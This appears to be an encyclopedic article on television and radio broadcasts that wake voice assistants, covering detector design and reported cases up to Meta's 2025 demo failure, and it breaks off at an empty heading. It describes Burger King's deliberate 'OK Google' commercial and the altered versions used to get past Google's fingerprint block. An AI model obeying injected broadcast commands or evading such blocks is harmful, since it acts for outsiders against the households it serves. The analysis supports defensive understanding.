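# Broadcasts that trigger many AI voice assistants at once

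## How a voice assistant decides that it is being addressed

A voice assistant is a program that carries out spoken requests. The best known are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, and Google Assistant and its newer counterpart, Gemini for Home. They run on speakers, phones, watches and other household devices, and people use them to play music, set timers, control lights and locks, send messages and shop. The device usually keeps its microphone on but treats sound as a request only after it detects a wake word, which is a name or phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google".

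A voice assistant may activate when an advertisement or song on television or radio contains its wake word, or something close to it, even though nobody in the room meant to address it. This is a false wake, and Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* give "Alexa" spoken on the radio or television as an example. A broadcast trigger is sound in one programme, advertisement or recording that activates assistants in many places. How an assistant responds to the sound depends on a series of checks. Engineers built most of them to establish whether someone said the wake word, which is easier than establishing whether someone in the room was talking to the assistant.

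### From sound to action

Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) describes how the Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, detects a wake word such as "Alexa". The Echo holds a short stretch of sound in temporary memory and continuously overwrites it. A small program on the device compares the sound with the pattern of the wake word. The Echo sends no audio until that program finds a match or someone presses a button.

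Apple described the inside of such a detector in an early article on "Hey Siri". The microphone delivers 16,000 samples a second. Software condenses them into frames, each summarising the sound spectrum over about a hundredth of a second, and feeds about twenty frames at a time to a neural network. For each moment the network estimates the probability of some twenty classes of sound: the pieces of "Hey Siri", silence, and other speech. A further calculation checks whether the right pieces came in the right order:

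$$F_{i,t} = \max\{\, s_i + F_{i,t-1},\ \ m_{i-1} + F_{i-1,t-1} \,\} + q_{i,t}$$

Here $F_{i,t}$ is the running score for having reached piece $i$ of the phrase at frame $t$, and $q_{i,t}$ measures how well the current sound fits that piece. The two terms in braces cover the cases where the speaker is still on the same piece, with a penalty $s_i$, or has just moved on from the previous one, with a penalty $m_{i-1}$. The calculation keeps the higher of the two. The running score for the last piece serves as the score for the whole phrase, and Siri wakes if it is high enough.

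The detector is small because it runs all day. In *Robust Wake-up Word Detection by Two-stage Multi-resolution Ensembles*, López, Luque and colleagues (2023) report that their always-on stage needs 144,400 operations, compared with 456.6 million if the stronger model ran continuously. They tuned the small stage to miss few genuine wake words and used the stronger stage to reject false detections. Apple's iPhone detector had the same arrangement, with a small network on a low-power processor and a larger one on the main processor.

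Amazon runs another check on its servers. Once the Echo finds a match, its light turns blue and it streams audio to the cloud, including a fraction of a second from before the wake word. Larger models there analyse the word again, and if they cannot confirm it, processing stops. Apple's server could likewise send the phone back to sleep if the main speech recogniser recognised the phrase as something like "Hey Seriously".

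Speech recognition then turns the rest of the audio into text. In Amazon's example, it produces several candidate transcriptions, including "watt is the weather in menlo park", and the system uses the one with the highest confidence. The interpretation stage classifies the request as a weather query and resolves "Menlo Park" to a location code. It passes the query type and the code to a skill, Alexa's term for an application that carries out the request. The skill fetches the forecast, and a speech synthesiser reads out the reply.

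A second check of the wake word corrects confusions between similar sounds. It does not help when an actor really says "Alexa", because a more accurate check will only confirm the word. Some systems therefore also examine the speech after it. A later Apple article on the iOS 17 system described a stage that analyses the full utterance and can override the decision to wake. This stage uses the recogniser's uncertainty about the words, acoustic features such as intonation, and whether the text reads like a request or ordinary conversation.

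Researchers call this task device-directed speech detection. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) cites two earlier detectors with equal error rates of 5.2 and 6.5 per cent. When tuned to wrongly accept and wrongly reject speech at the same rate, they misjudged about one utterance in 15 to 20. Advertisements that demonstrate an assistant are especially hard to judge from their wording, because the actor's line is a well-formed request.

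### The threshold

The detector outputs a number, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the device wakes. Apple measured false activations per hour and the proportion of genuine attempts that fail (missed wakes). For a given model, moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, as the invented scores below show.

| Sound | Meant for the assistant? | Score | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 |
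|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident says the wake word nearby | Yes | 0.97 | Wakes | Wakes |
| Resident says it across the kitchen | Yes | 0.88 | Wakes | Wakes |
| Resident says it over a running tap | Yes | 0.74 | Wakes | Missed wake |
| Child says it from the hallway | Yes | 0.66 | Wakes | Missed wake |
| Resident mumbles it through a scarf | Yes | 0.52 | Missed wake | Missed wake |
| Actor says it in a television advertisement | No | 0.91 | False wake | False wake |
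| Guest says a similar first name | No | 0.71 | False wake | Stays idle |
| Radio host says a similar phrase | No | 0.63 | False wake | Stays idle |
| Two people discuss dinner | No | 0.22 | Stays idle | Stays idle |
| Dishwasher runs | No | 0.05 | Stays idle | Stays idle |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 cuts the false wakes from three to one but increases the missed wakes from one to three. The advertisement still wakes the assistant because the actor says the actual wake word clearly. A threshold of 0.95 would exclude the advertisement, but it would also exclude four of the five genuine requests.

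Google lets users make part of this choice. According to its help page on "Hey Google" sensitivity, they should make a speaker less sensitive if it activates too often and more sensitive if it fails to respond. Apple's detector became more sensitive for a few seconds after a near miss, on the assumption that a person whom the phone had ignored would repeat the phrase. A better model can reduce both kinds of error at once. Amazon's *Alexa scientists present two new techniques that improve wake word performance* (2018) reported about 16 per cent fewer missed wakes and 37 per cent fewer false alarms from one change in how the detector models background noise.

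Published error rates do not always count a response to a real wake word from a loudspeaker as an error. Apple tested its detector on thousands of hours of recordings, including podcasts, and labelled any "Hey Siri" in them so that a response would not count against the detector. It tracked activations by people other than the phone's owner separately. Amazon's FAQs, by contrast, classify responses to both the name "Alex" and a broadcast "Alexa" as false wakes, although the detector has identified the word correctly in the second case.

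### Waking, understanding, starting and completing

Saying that a broadcast "set off" an assistant can mean only that the device woke, or that it also recognized a command, started an action, or completed one.

A lit ring on an Echo is weak evidence that the device woke, because the cloud check may close the audio stream a moment later. It does not show that the device understood the request. The evidence for that is the text transcript in the customer's Alexa history. Google's troubleshooting page also separates waking from understanding. The user first looks at the lights to see whether the speaker recognised "Hey Google", then asks it to repeat the question to see whether it recognised the words.

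An assistant can also understand a command but not complete it. Alexa responds to "Alexa, set the timer" by asking "Timer for how long?" and sets no timer if nobody answers. Amazon enables voice purchasing by default, but a customer can turn it off or require a spoken confirmation code. If a code is required, an order from the television should end with Alexa asking for it. Proof that an action was completed must therefore come from separate evidence, such as an order record, a sent message, or a lamp that changed state.

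### Whose voice, and from where

Speech recognition works out what someone said, while speaker recognition works out who said it. An assistant can do one without the other. Apple designed its original always-on detector to respond to anyone nearby who said the trigger phrase. It then added an enrolment step, in which the owner says a few sample phrases and the phone compares later voices with them.

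Speaker verification works well against broadcasts on a phone with one owner. *A Cascade Architecture for Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices* (2017), from Google, found that it cut false activations by a factor of five to ten, because it almost always rejected other people, television and radio. It raised the rate of missed wakes by less than one percentage point.

A smart speaker in a kitchen has to serve the whole family and its visitors, so refusing unknown voices would defeat its purpose. Google's Voice Match can link up to six people to one device. According to an older Google help page, the device treats a voice that matches none of them as a guest's and withholds personal results such as calendar entries, but still accepts the request. The same page warns that a voice similar to the user's might also gain access to those results.

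Even a correct voice match does not show that the speaker is in the room, because a recording of the owner can match too. A loudspeaker can produce much the same pattern of air pressure at the microphone as a person speaking. An Echo estimates the direction a sound comes from, but sound from a television also comes from a particular direction. Another sensor may provide better evidence that someone is present. Some Echo Show devices, which have screens and cameras, let a user interrupt Alexa without the wake word when the camera detects that the person is in view and facing the screen.

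### Separate components and audio-language models

The chain in Amazon's 2018 account has separate components, and the recogniser passes only text to the interpreter. *TASTE2* (2026) points out that when a large language model does the interpreting in such a chain, emotion, intonation and speaking rate cannot influence it. Any acoustic hint that a voice came from a television is lost at the same point, so only an earlier check can use it.

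An audio-language model is a large language model that takes sound as direct input and may also use tools. *FireRedChat* (2025) describes an intermediate, "semi-cascaded" system in which one audio model handles both recognition and interpretation and a separate component produces the speech. Commercial assistants also mix designs. Amazon told VentureBeat that Alexa+, the current generation of Alexa, incorporates parts of Nova Sonic, Amazon's unified speech model. But Amazon also says in its FAQs that it still creates a text transcript to help Alexa interpret a request.

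A model with access to the sound could in principle detect that a voice belongs to an advertisement, but it may not use all the information it receives. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared four audio-language models with chains that first transcribed the speech, and for three of them built a chain around the same underlying language model. One of the three, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its chain. When both put a news item under the wrong topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96 per cent of the time. Billa then erased text-related information from the internal states of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Erasing pitch and loudness lowered accuracy at recognising emotion in natural speech by about three percentage points for Ultravox and eighteen for Qwen2-Audio.

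Billa did not test whether a model can tell a loudspeaker from a live voice, and none of the four models is a home assistant. Still, the models received the sound and made little use of it. *Still Between Us?* (2026) similarly found that when a second person broke into a conversation, current models responded as if there were a single speaker. Further training on purpose-made examples improved this considerably, which suggests that the problem lies more in the training than in the design.

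Newer assistants can also do more after a false wake. In the older chain, a request had to match an intent that the interpreter could classify, whereas Alexa+ takes open-ended requests and can draft and send email from a linked account. A conversation still starts with the wake word, but joining Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode, which accepts further requests without it. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may sometimes mistake speech between people for a request. Google's *Make chats more natural and efficient with Continued Conversation* describes a similar option, for guests as well as residents, that keeps the microphone active for a few seconds after each answer. The microphone can also pick up a television during that time. According to Android Authority, Google has since said that Gemini for Home has become better at ignoring background speech.

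### One signal, many receivers

A broadcast delivers the same recording to similar devices in many homes at nearly the same moment. Amazon (2026) counts "hundreds of millions" of customers using the new Alexa. The devices that run one assistant and depend on its maker's software and servers form a fleet, and Amazon regularly updates the detectors in its fleet. That fleet includes other companies' products. When Amazon opened its cloud check to outside manufacturers, the first of their devices to use it was a thermostat.

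Ordinary false wakes are scattered over time. If each of a million speakers had one a week, about the lowest rate that Apple's tests aimed to measure, the servers would receive fewer than two a second, each with different audio. If one advertisement reached the same speakers and woke one in a hundred, the servers would receive 10,000 activations within seconds, all carrying the same words. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and the real share would vary with the volume of the television, the shape of the room and the wake word that each household has chosen. But the false wakes would no longer be independent, because if the actor's voice scores well above the threshold on one speaker, it will probably do so on many others, and the same command will follow. The maker can also detect such a broadcast by comparing audio across homes, since identical recordings arriving from thousands of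 addresses at once are unlikely to come from thousands of people talking.

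## Reported cases of broadcasts waking assistants

Broadcasts were triggering voice assistants before smart speakers went on sale. In June 2014, some months before Amazon launched the Echo, owners of a games console complained that a broadcast had triggered it. Later reports involve products from Amazon, Google, Apple and Meta. Most of the evidence comes from owners who posted or wrote in about what their own device did. Journalists sometimes reproduced the trigger on their own devices, and companies sometimes confirmed part of the story, but none of the reports includes a count of the devices that woke.

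### A console, some phones and a thermostat

Microsoft's Xbox One console took spoken commands through Kinect, a sensor with microphones and cameras. Near the start of a television advertisement for the console, the actor Aaron Paul said "Xbox On". The BBC, in *E3* (2014), quoted owners whose consoles had switched on when he said it. One of them, the British technology blogger Qassim Farid, wrote that his console had then used its infrared transmitter to switch off his television. Another complained that the advertisement "keeps turning my console on". A Microsoft spokesman had no comment, but noted that earlier advertisements had also contained voice commands.

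The BBC also found a precedent from November 2013. Xbox owner Tim Kimberl had posted a video in which an internet advertisement containing the words "Xbox go to Dead Rising 3" launched that game on his console. A video is better evidence than a complaint because anyone can see the response follow the command.

The Xbox story grew as people retold it. In January 2017 The Register wrote, in *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'*, that people had blamed the advertisement for making consoles across the United States start up and launch the game Titanfall every time it aired. The BBC's 2014 article doesn't mention Titanfall or consoles responding every time the advertisement aired, and two of the owners it named lived in Britain.

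Microsoft's trigger seems to have been an accident, but a year later Toyota's Swedish business tried to create one on purpose. Its advertising agency, Saatchi & Saatchi, described the campaign in *‘A SIRIous Safety Message’*. Radio advertisements gave drivers' phones voice commands to turn on airplane mode, which blocks calls and messages. One version addressed Siri and another addressed Android phones, and both ran at rush hour in the week before the holidays. The Siri version could work only on phones that were plugged in. Trend Hunter's *Toyota Promotes In-Car Safety with the Help of Siri* (2015) dates the campaign to July of that year. The agency's account is good evidence of what Toyota intended but weak evidence that any phones responded, because it gives no figure for how many did and the agency had every reason to present the idea as a success.

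There is better evidence that a broadcast by NPR, the American public radio network, triggered assistants, although NPR did not intend it to. In March 2016 it aired a segment about the Echo, and listeners wrote in to say that their own Echos had responded. A follow-up item, *Listen Up*, named three of these listeners. Roy Hagar said the story had prompted Alexa to reset his thermostat to 70 degrees Fahrenheit (about 21 degrees Celsius). Jeff Finan said his Echo, which was right next to his radio, started playing an NPR news summary while he was trying to hear the story. Marc-Paul Lee wrote only that his unit "started going crazy too".

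Two years later an NPR article, WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation*, quoted some of the broadcast. The segment contained a request to Alexa for a news bulletin and the line "Alexa, turn on CNN. Set the temperature to 70 degrees." Hagar's and Finan's devices had therefore carried out specific commands from the broadcast, which makes coincidence unlikely and the thermostat change the best-supported physical effect in any of these cases. NPR did not say what the thermostat had read before, whether anyone had checked the transcript in Hagar's Alexa history, or how many other listeners had an Echo in the room that did not respond.

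### The San Diego dollhouses

On 5 January 2017, the San Diego station XETV (CW6) ran a story about a six-year-old girl in Dallas who had asked her family's Echo Dot for a dollhouse and cookies and received both. The presenter Jim Patton said, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'"

The station then reported, as quoted by Adweek, that viewers "all over San Diego" had complained that their Echos "had tried to order" dollhouses. The BBC likewise wrote in *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment* that some devices had reportedly woken and tried to order. CNN went further in *News report on accidental Amazon Alexa order sets off viewer devices* (2017), writing first that the Echos "tried" to order and then, a sentence later, that viewers were complaining that the devices "were ordering unwanted dollhouses". Fortune (2017) also went further, describing a "shopping spree"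 and "erroneous purchases". These articles all appear to be based on the same local report, and none adds a named viewer, an order record or a delivery.

In February 2017, the fact-checking site Snopes looked for completed purchases and found people repeating the story but no confirmed cases. Amazon told Snopes that a customer has to ask Alexa to order a product and then say "yes" to confirm the purchase. Snopes also tried various requests on two Alexa devices. Only the word "order" seemed to start a purchase, and each time the device presented the item and its price and waited for a spoken answer.

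The confirmation step can explain why viewers complained although nobody has documented a purchase. Viewers could fairly say that an Echo had tried to order a dollhouse if it found one for sale and asked whether to buy it, but the purchase would not go through unless someone answered "yes". Patton had also said "ordered", not "order", so the devices would have had to miss the end of the word to detect a command, which is a small error for a speech recogniser. The Register's headline also changed "ordered" to "order", turning his remark into a command.

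Snopes's tests do not rule out purchases, however. Snopes ran them on two devices about a month after the broadcast, and it could not reproduce the Dallas order either. The girl's mother had shown a log in which Alexa appeared to say that it could not find an answer to the question, yet the BBC reported that the dollhouse and a large tin of cookies arrived the next morning. The failure to reproduce the San Diego orders is weak evidence against them, because the tests also failed to reproduce an order that apparently did go through.

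An assistant can also mishear a spoken confirmation. In 2018, with no broadcast involved, an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. Amazon's explanation, quoted by WHYY, was that the device woke at a word that sounded like "Alexa", took later conversation as a request to send a message, asked the couple to confirm the contact's name, and interpreted more background talk as "right". A television that is still on could supply a "yes" in the same way. The San Diego complaints about attempted orders are therefore credible, but no completed purchases have been documented. Amazon told the station that customers can change their shopping settings and return accidental orders free of charge. That is its general policy, so it doesn't show whether anyone needed to return a dollhouse.

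### Two advertisements that said "OK Google"

A month after the San Diego case, Google set off its own speakers with a Super Bowl commercial for Google Home, in which actors gave commands beginning "OK Google". According to Wired's *How to Keep Amazon Echo and Google Home From Responding* (2017), Home speakers played whale noises, switched on hallway lights and recited a substitute for cardamom. Reisinger (2017), writing in Fortune, reported that several owners had posted that the commercial kept setting off their speakers, but found it unclear whether any of the commands had operated other devices in the home. The lights are therefore a weaker example of a physical effect than Hagar's thermostat.

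Google and Amazon told Wired they altered the sound of their television advertisements to make them less likely to trigger voice assistants. The changes evidently did not prevent this in every home during the Super Bowl. Google said it was working on a way for its devices to ignore commercials altogether. By the following year, Amazon was also using acoustic fingerprints to recognise its own commercials, as Fortune (2018) reported.

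On 12 April 2017, Burger King released a 15-second commercial in which an actor in the chain's uniform says he has too little time to list the ingredients of the Whopper, its best-known hamburger. He leans towards the camera and asks, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) reported that the company openly said it meant to trigger Google Home, which would then read out the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper. Google had no part in the campaign. Engadget (2017) listed six channels that were due to carry the commercial nationally in prime time.

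Burger King's TV commercial triggered phones and speakers around the country, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*, which described it as probably the first commercial to trigger such devices deliberately. Toyota's radio campaign had come almost two years earlier, but there is much better evidence that Burger King's commercial worked, because owners filmed their devices responding and journalists tested it.

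The company had apparently prepared the answer to its ad's question too. The first sentence of the Wikipedia article described a flame-grilled patty of "100% beef with no preservatives or fillers". The user who wrote it, "Fermachado123", had a name similar to that of Fernando Machado, Burger King's senior vice president for global brand management. The company neither confirmed nor denied that he was the editor, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New Burger King ad triggers viewers Google Home devices* (2017), which presents the edit as an attempt to repair the page after vandalism. Price (2017), in *Watching Burger King’s Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy*, wrote instead that Burger King had put its own copy there beforehand. Kell's article supports Price's order of events, since it came out at noon on the day of the release and already quoted the promotional sentence as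 the opening of the entry.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and many people edited the Whopper article once the commercial attracted attention. Connecticut Public's *OK Google, Burger King Hijacked Your Speakers ... And Failed Pretty Quickly* (2017) reports that for a while the listed ingredients included rat, toenail clippings, cyanide and a "medium-sized child", and that another version called the Whopper the chain's worst hamburger. It is uncertain how many households heard any of these edits. At least one Google Home read out a newly edited version within minutes of the change, but in Engadget's tests the speaker was still reciting Burger King's text after the page had changed. The commercial determined only the question, and the reply in each home came from a page that neither Burger King nor Google controlled.

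The commercial stopped working about three hours after its launch. The Review-Journal reported that the speaker then lit up at the actor's question but stayed silent, though it still answered when a person asked for the definition of a Whopper burger. The light indicates that the speaker still detected "OK Google" and that something stopped the request afterwards, although several news reports said that the commercial no longer woke the device.

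Google did not answer the Review-Journal's questions. The main evidence that Google blocked the commercial is Burger King's statement to the New York Times that Google had made changes to stop it from working. The Financial Times, quoted by Connecticut Public, guessed that Google's servers checked the sound against a list of blocked acoustic fingerprints before allowing a response. An acoustic fingerprint is a compact summary of a recording, used to recognise it when it is heard again. The guess fits both observations, because a check on the servers would come after the light and would not affect a person who asked the same question.

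Burger King responded the same evening with altered versions of the commercial, which ran during Jimmy Kimmel's and Jimmy Fallon's talk shows. A spokeswoman said that these "100% triggered" the speakers. She was also promoting the campaign, citing a 300 per cent rise in Twitter conversation about the company, and the reports include no independent test of the new versions. If she was right, Google had blocked only one recording, and a slightly different one could get past the block.

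Price, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute at New York University, objected that the commercial had turned the wake word, a privacy control, against the people it protects. He argued that if someone else's recording contains the wake word, the device may transmit whatever the household is saying at the time, and American police could then obtain that audio from Google without a warrant. Even a harmless question about a hamburger could therefore expose a private conversation, though Price identified no household whose conversation had reached Google this way. Roberts (2017), in *Burger King’s Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, judged the commercial outrageous but not illegal.

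### Later programmes and advertisements

On 13 September 2017 the cartoon *South Park* opened its twenty-first season with an episode in which characters shouted one command after another at Echo and Google Home speakers. Pullen (2017), in *Amazon Echo Owners Were Pranked by South Park*, reported that the episode had added reminders, alarms and shopping list items to viewers' own devices. Digital Trends reported that the character Eric Cartman told Alexa to add obscene items to his shopping list, and that the same items appeared on viewers' lists. One viewer posted a video in which Cartman says "good night" and the viewer's Echo answers him.

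In the posts BGR collected, one viewer counted about 15 activations before unplugging the device. Another ended up with an obscene entry on the shopping list and an alarm set for seven the next morning, and a third said the episode was confusing a Google Home. Unlike a spoken answer, an alarm outlasts the programme and can surprise someone who was not in the room when it aired. It is unclear from the reports how many homes had such alarms. Pullen treated the episode as a prank on viewers but quoted nobody from the programme about whether the writers had planned it.

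In April 2018, a few months after Apple's HomePod speaker went on sale, several Reddit users reported a similar case, a TNT advertisement for basketball that contained the words "Hey Siri show me the NBA schedule". One of them said that it had triggered a HomePod. AppleInsider then tried the advertisement on an iPhone and an iPad at a normal distance from a television, and neither responded. The difference could be because the HomePod's microphones are designed to pick up a voice from across a room, or because Apple's phones and tablets are trained to recognise their owner's voice during set-up. AppleInsider's limited test could not separate the two explanations, but the result fits Google's finding that having a phone check who is speaking removes most activations by television and radio.

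In July 2022 the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* had a contestant named Alexa Jakob, and the host, Ken Jennings, repeatedly said her name. According to *Jeopardy! Contestant's Name Awakens Alexa Devices* (2022), viewers complained that each mention set off their Echos. One reported that Alexa had replied "I don't know the answer to that", so the device had not only woken but also treated part of the programme as a question. Amazon's customer service apologised and suggested muting the device temporarily. Jakob, an electrical engineer, told viewers she could not do much about it. Quiz shows cannot easily avoid a contestant's name, so they have less scope to prevent the problem than advertisers, who can alter a recording before it airs.

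### One phrase in a crowded building

Meta had a related failure at Connect, its developer conference, in September 2025. It happened in a shared space rather than through a broadcast into homes, but it is the only one of these cases in which the company responsible said that simultaneous activations had overloaded a server.

Meta sells Ray-Ban glasses with a built-in assistant, Meta AI, which wakes to "Hey Meta". A feature called Live AI lets the wearer keep talking to the assistant without repeating the wake word, while the glasses continuously stream what the wearer sees to it. For the opening presentation, the chef Jack Mancuso stood in a kitchen on Meta's campus, where he was to make a Korean-inspired steak sauce with the assistant's help.

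UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025) describes what the audience saw. Mancuso said "Hey Meta, start Live AI", and the assistant complimented him on his soy sauce and other ingredients. When he asked what to do first, the assistant told him he had already combined the base ingredients, which he had not, and kept repeating this when he tried again. Mancuso gave up, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, blamed the Wi-Fi.

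Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different explanation in a question-and-answer session on Instagram. He said that Mancuso's words, carried over the venue's loudspeakers, had started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had also sent Live AI traffic to a development server to isolate the demonstration from other users, but it had done this "for everyone in that building on those access points", as quoted in TechRadar's *'We DDoS'd ourselves'* (2025). The audience's glasses therefore used the same server as the chef's, and the combined traffic overwhelmed it.

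Bosworth summed this up as "We DDoS'd ourselves". A distributed denial-of-service attack, or DDoS, floods a server with traffic from many sources until it can no longer serve its users. In this case there was no attacker, and the glasses were working as designed. The rehearsal had gone smoothly because far fewer glasses were in the building.

In Bosworth's account, the overload happened because the phrase started sessions on the audience's glasses as well as Mancuso's, and because Meta had sent that traffic to a development server instead of the servers that normally handle its customers. The account shows that one phrase can start many sessions at once, but not that this would bring down a maker's ordinary service. An accidental Live AI session also puts more load on servers than a question about a hamburger, because it can keep sending video.

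Bosworth did not say why an overloaded server would make the assistant insist that the ingredients were already mixed, instead of not answering. UploadVR suggested that the server might have returned stored replies from a rehearsal, or that Meta might have faked part of the demonstration, but had no evidence to decide between the two explanations. Bosworth also did not say how many glasses woke. He later mentioned "2500 radios, 3000 radios" in the room, but he was talking about wireless devices in general and was plainly guessing. A second demonstration in the same presentation, a video call to Zuckerberg's glasses, failed because of an unrelated software bug.

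UploadVR argued that voice authentication, which Meta AI did not have, would have prevented the failure. That is plausible for glasses because, like phones, they usually have a single user.

### What case reports can establish

The cases differ in how far along the chain from waking to a completed action the evidence reaches.

| Case | Furthest effect reported | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox One advertisement, 2014 | Console switched on; one television switched off | Owners' posts |
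| Toyota radio advertisements, 2015 | None documented on drivers' phones | Agency's description of its aim |
| NPR segment, 2016 | Thermostat reset | Named listener; matching words in the broadcast |
| San Diego newscast, 2017 | Attempted orders | Viewers' complaints to the station |
| Google's Super Bowl commercial, 2017 | Hallway lights switched on | Wired; Reisinger found this unclear |
| Burger King commercial, 2017 | Wikipedia text read aloud | Video, press tests and the company |
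| *South Park*, 2017 | Alarms set; shopping lists changed | Viewers' posts |
| NBA advertisement, 2018 | HomePod woke | Posts on Reddit |
| *Jeopardy!*, 2022 | Alexa gave a spoken reply | Viewers' posts |
| Meta Connect, 2025 | Live AI started; server overloaded | Bosworth's explanation |

The individual reports often lack detail, but together they leave little doubt that broadcasts wake assistants and that some assistants then act on what they hear. Unconnected people reported the same behavior in products from different makers, and in several cases the device's action matched the words on air. False memory or invention could explain one such report, but is unlikely to explain them all.

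These reports don't show how common the problem is. NPR named three listeners whose Echoes responded to a segment, but they might have been most of the people who had an Echo within earshot or a tiny fraction of them. Owners whose devices stay idle during a commercial have nothing to post about, so posts don't show how many devices picked up the same sound without activating. The number of articles doesn't help either, since half a dozen articles about San Diego can all rely on one station's account of its viewers' complaints.

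Catalogues of incidents also have these problems. *Incident 34* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, groups many Alexa cases together, so the number of entries in the database doesn't show how many events occurred. The entry also lists Alexa as the assistant that played whale sounds in response to a Super Bowl advertisement, but Wired had reported that it was Google Home.

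The dates are also a poor measure of how often broadcasts wake assistants. Eight of the ten cases fall between 2014 and 2018, when talking to a speaker was still a novelty and a cartoon that set one off made an easy news story. Fewer articles in later years could mean that detectors improved or that journalists lost interest. Google was still working on accidental activations in June 2026, when Android Authority reported an update meant to help Gemini for Home filter them out, although that update was not specifically about broadcasts.

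The assistants' makers are better placed to count activations because their servers receive the requests. But Microsoft had no comment on the Xbox advertisement, Google did not reply to questions about Burger King, and Amazon responded to the viewers in San Diego and the *Jeopardy!* audience with information about shopping settings, returns and the mute button.

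## Rulings and investigations on broadcasts that set off machines

Journalists had no way to check viewers' complaints against the makers' records, but a regulator can ask a company what its records show. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the country's advertising codes, asked Amazon about a viewer's complaint over an Echo advertisement. Amazon confirmed that the viewer's device had produced an order.

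### The cat-food order

The television advertisement, which the viewer saw on 5 October 2017, showed people using an Echo Dot, a small version of Amazon's speaker. A man said, "Alexa, re-order Purina cat food", and Alexa replied that it had found the product and asked whether he wanted to buy it. The viewer complained that their Echo Dot had ordered cat food after the advertisement and argued that the man's line was socially irresponsible.

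Amazon told the ASA that it marked its advertisements so that they would not trigger customers' devices. If the marking failed, customers still had to confirm a purchase, and Amazon would automatically cancel any order that nobody confirmed. Amazon's records showed that an order for Purina cat food was placed on the viewer's device that day and that the viewer cancelled it immediately. Clearcast, which checks British television advertisements before they air, had approved this one after Amazon gave it similar assurances.

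The ASA did not uphold the complaint. It accepted that the advertisement had caused the Echo to start an order, but concluded that no purchase could go through without the account owner's knowledge. The advertisement therefore complied with rule 1.2 of the broadcast advertising code, which requires a sense of responsibility to the audience and to society. The Drum's *Amazon TV ad dodges ASA ban* (2018) reported that the ruling, which arose from a single complaint, was the regulator's first on a television advertisement that had accidentally activated a voice assistant.

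This is better evidence than anything from San Diego, because Amazon matched the order to the device and the day. It also shows that Amazon's marking did not work in at least one home, though the ruling doesn't include the reason or the number of other Echos that responded. Amazon described the order as a purchase order that the customer had cancelled, but also said that a purchase needed confirmation to take effect, so the order may still have been pending when the customer cancelled it.

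The ASA relied on Amazon's description of the safeguard and reported no test of its own. Its conclusion that an unnoticed purchase was impossible seems too strong, given that the Echo in Portland mistook background conversation for a spoken confirmation. The ruling is also of limited help with other companies' advertisements, because Amazon made the speaker and could promise to cancel the order, which an advertiser that triggers another company's speaker cannot do.

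### Whether the Burger King advertisement broke the law

Amazon said it was trying to prevent broadcasts from setting off voice assistants, but Burger King wanted its commercial to set off another company's speakers. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the commercial, so the legal analysis comes from lawyers and commentators.

Roberts judged the commercial legal and concluded that the law could not stop another company from doing the same. His evidence was an earlier complaint about the speakers themselves. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to examine whether always-on devices broke the Wiretap Act or the rules against unfair and deceptive practices, and the FTC declined to open an investigation. That decision is weak evidence on whether an advertiser may operate other people's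 speakers, and Roberts did not discuss the law on computer misuse.

*Prosecute Burger King for Their Illegal Google Home Attacks in Their Ads* (2017), a blog post published the next day, argued that the company had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. A Google Home is a computer, and neither its owner nor Google had given Burger King permission to use it. The blogger also cited the altered commercials that Burger King ran after Google's reported block as a sign that the company knew it was unwelcome and went ahead anyway.

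One commenter objected that Google Home answered anyone who spoke to it, so it was hard to call Burger King's access unauthorised. The blogger replied that the Act protects computers whether or not they check who is using them, and that intent distinguishes an advertiser from a neighbour whose shouted command happens to wake the speaker next door. Another commenter argued that the Act requires something beyond unauthorised access, such as damage, fraud or the taking of information, and that reading out a Wikipedia entry did not qualify. The blogger answered that the publicity was valuable to Burger King.

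The second objection is harder to overcome. *Will Smart Homes Be a New Target for Subliminal Messaging?*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the requirements in a discussion of commands that listeners cannot hear. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. The fraud provision requires an intent to defraud and a gain of more than $5,000. A separate provision covers obtaining information from a computer without authorisation. Burger King's publicity may well have been worth more than $5,000, but the company had announced what it was doing, and the information it obtained was a public web page that the speaker read to the household.

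The firm thought that playing a recorded command could plausibly count as "access", but said the question was unsettled and noted that courts had often rejected broad readings of unauthorised access. State laws on computer tampering raise the same difficulty. Roberts was therefore probably right that Burger King had little to fear, but mainly because its command did so little. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case against an advertiser that used a command to place an order for its own benefit.

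The consumer-protection arguments were directed at Google as much as at Burger King. Faith Kasparian, an intellectual property lawyer quoted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2017), thought it unreasonable that Google had no adequate way to stop a third party from activating the device. She suggested that the FTC could bring a claim against Google for not telling customers about this, and Google could take action against Burger King for exploiting its product. The FTC told the newspaper that it does not comment on whether an investigation exists, so it may have investigated even though there is no public case.

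European officials and lawyers also found no law that clearly applied. Johannes Caspar, a German data protection commissioner, promised to look closely at Google Home before it went on sale in Germany, again putting the burden on the maker. In Britain, Legal Cheek found no law that dealt directly with such advertisements but thought the Computer Misuse Act 1990 might apply. That Act covers causing a computer to perform a function in order to gain unauthorised access to a program or data.

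### The radio show that triggered emergency alerts

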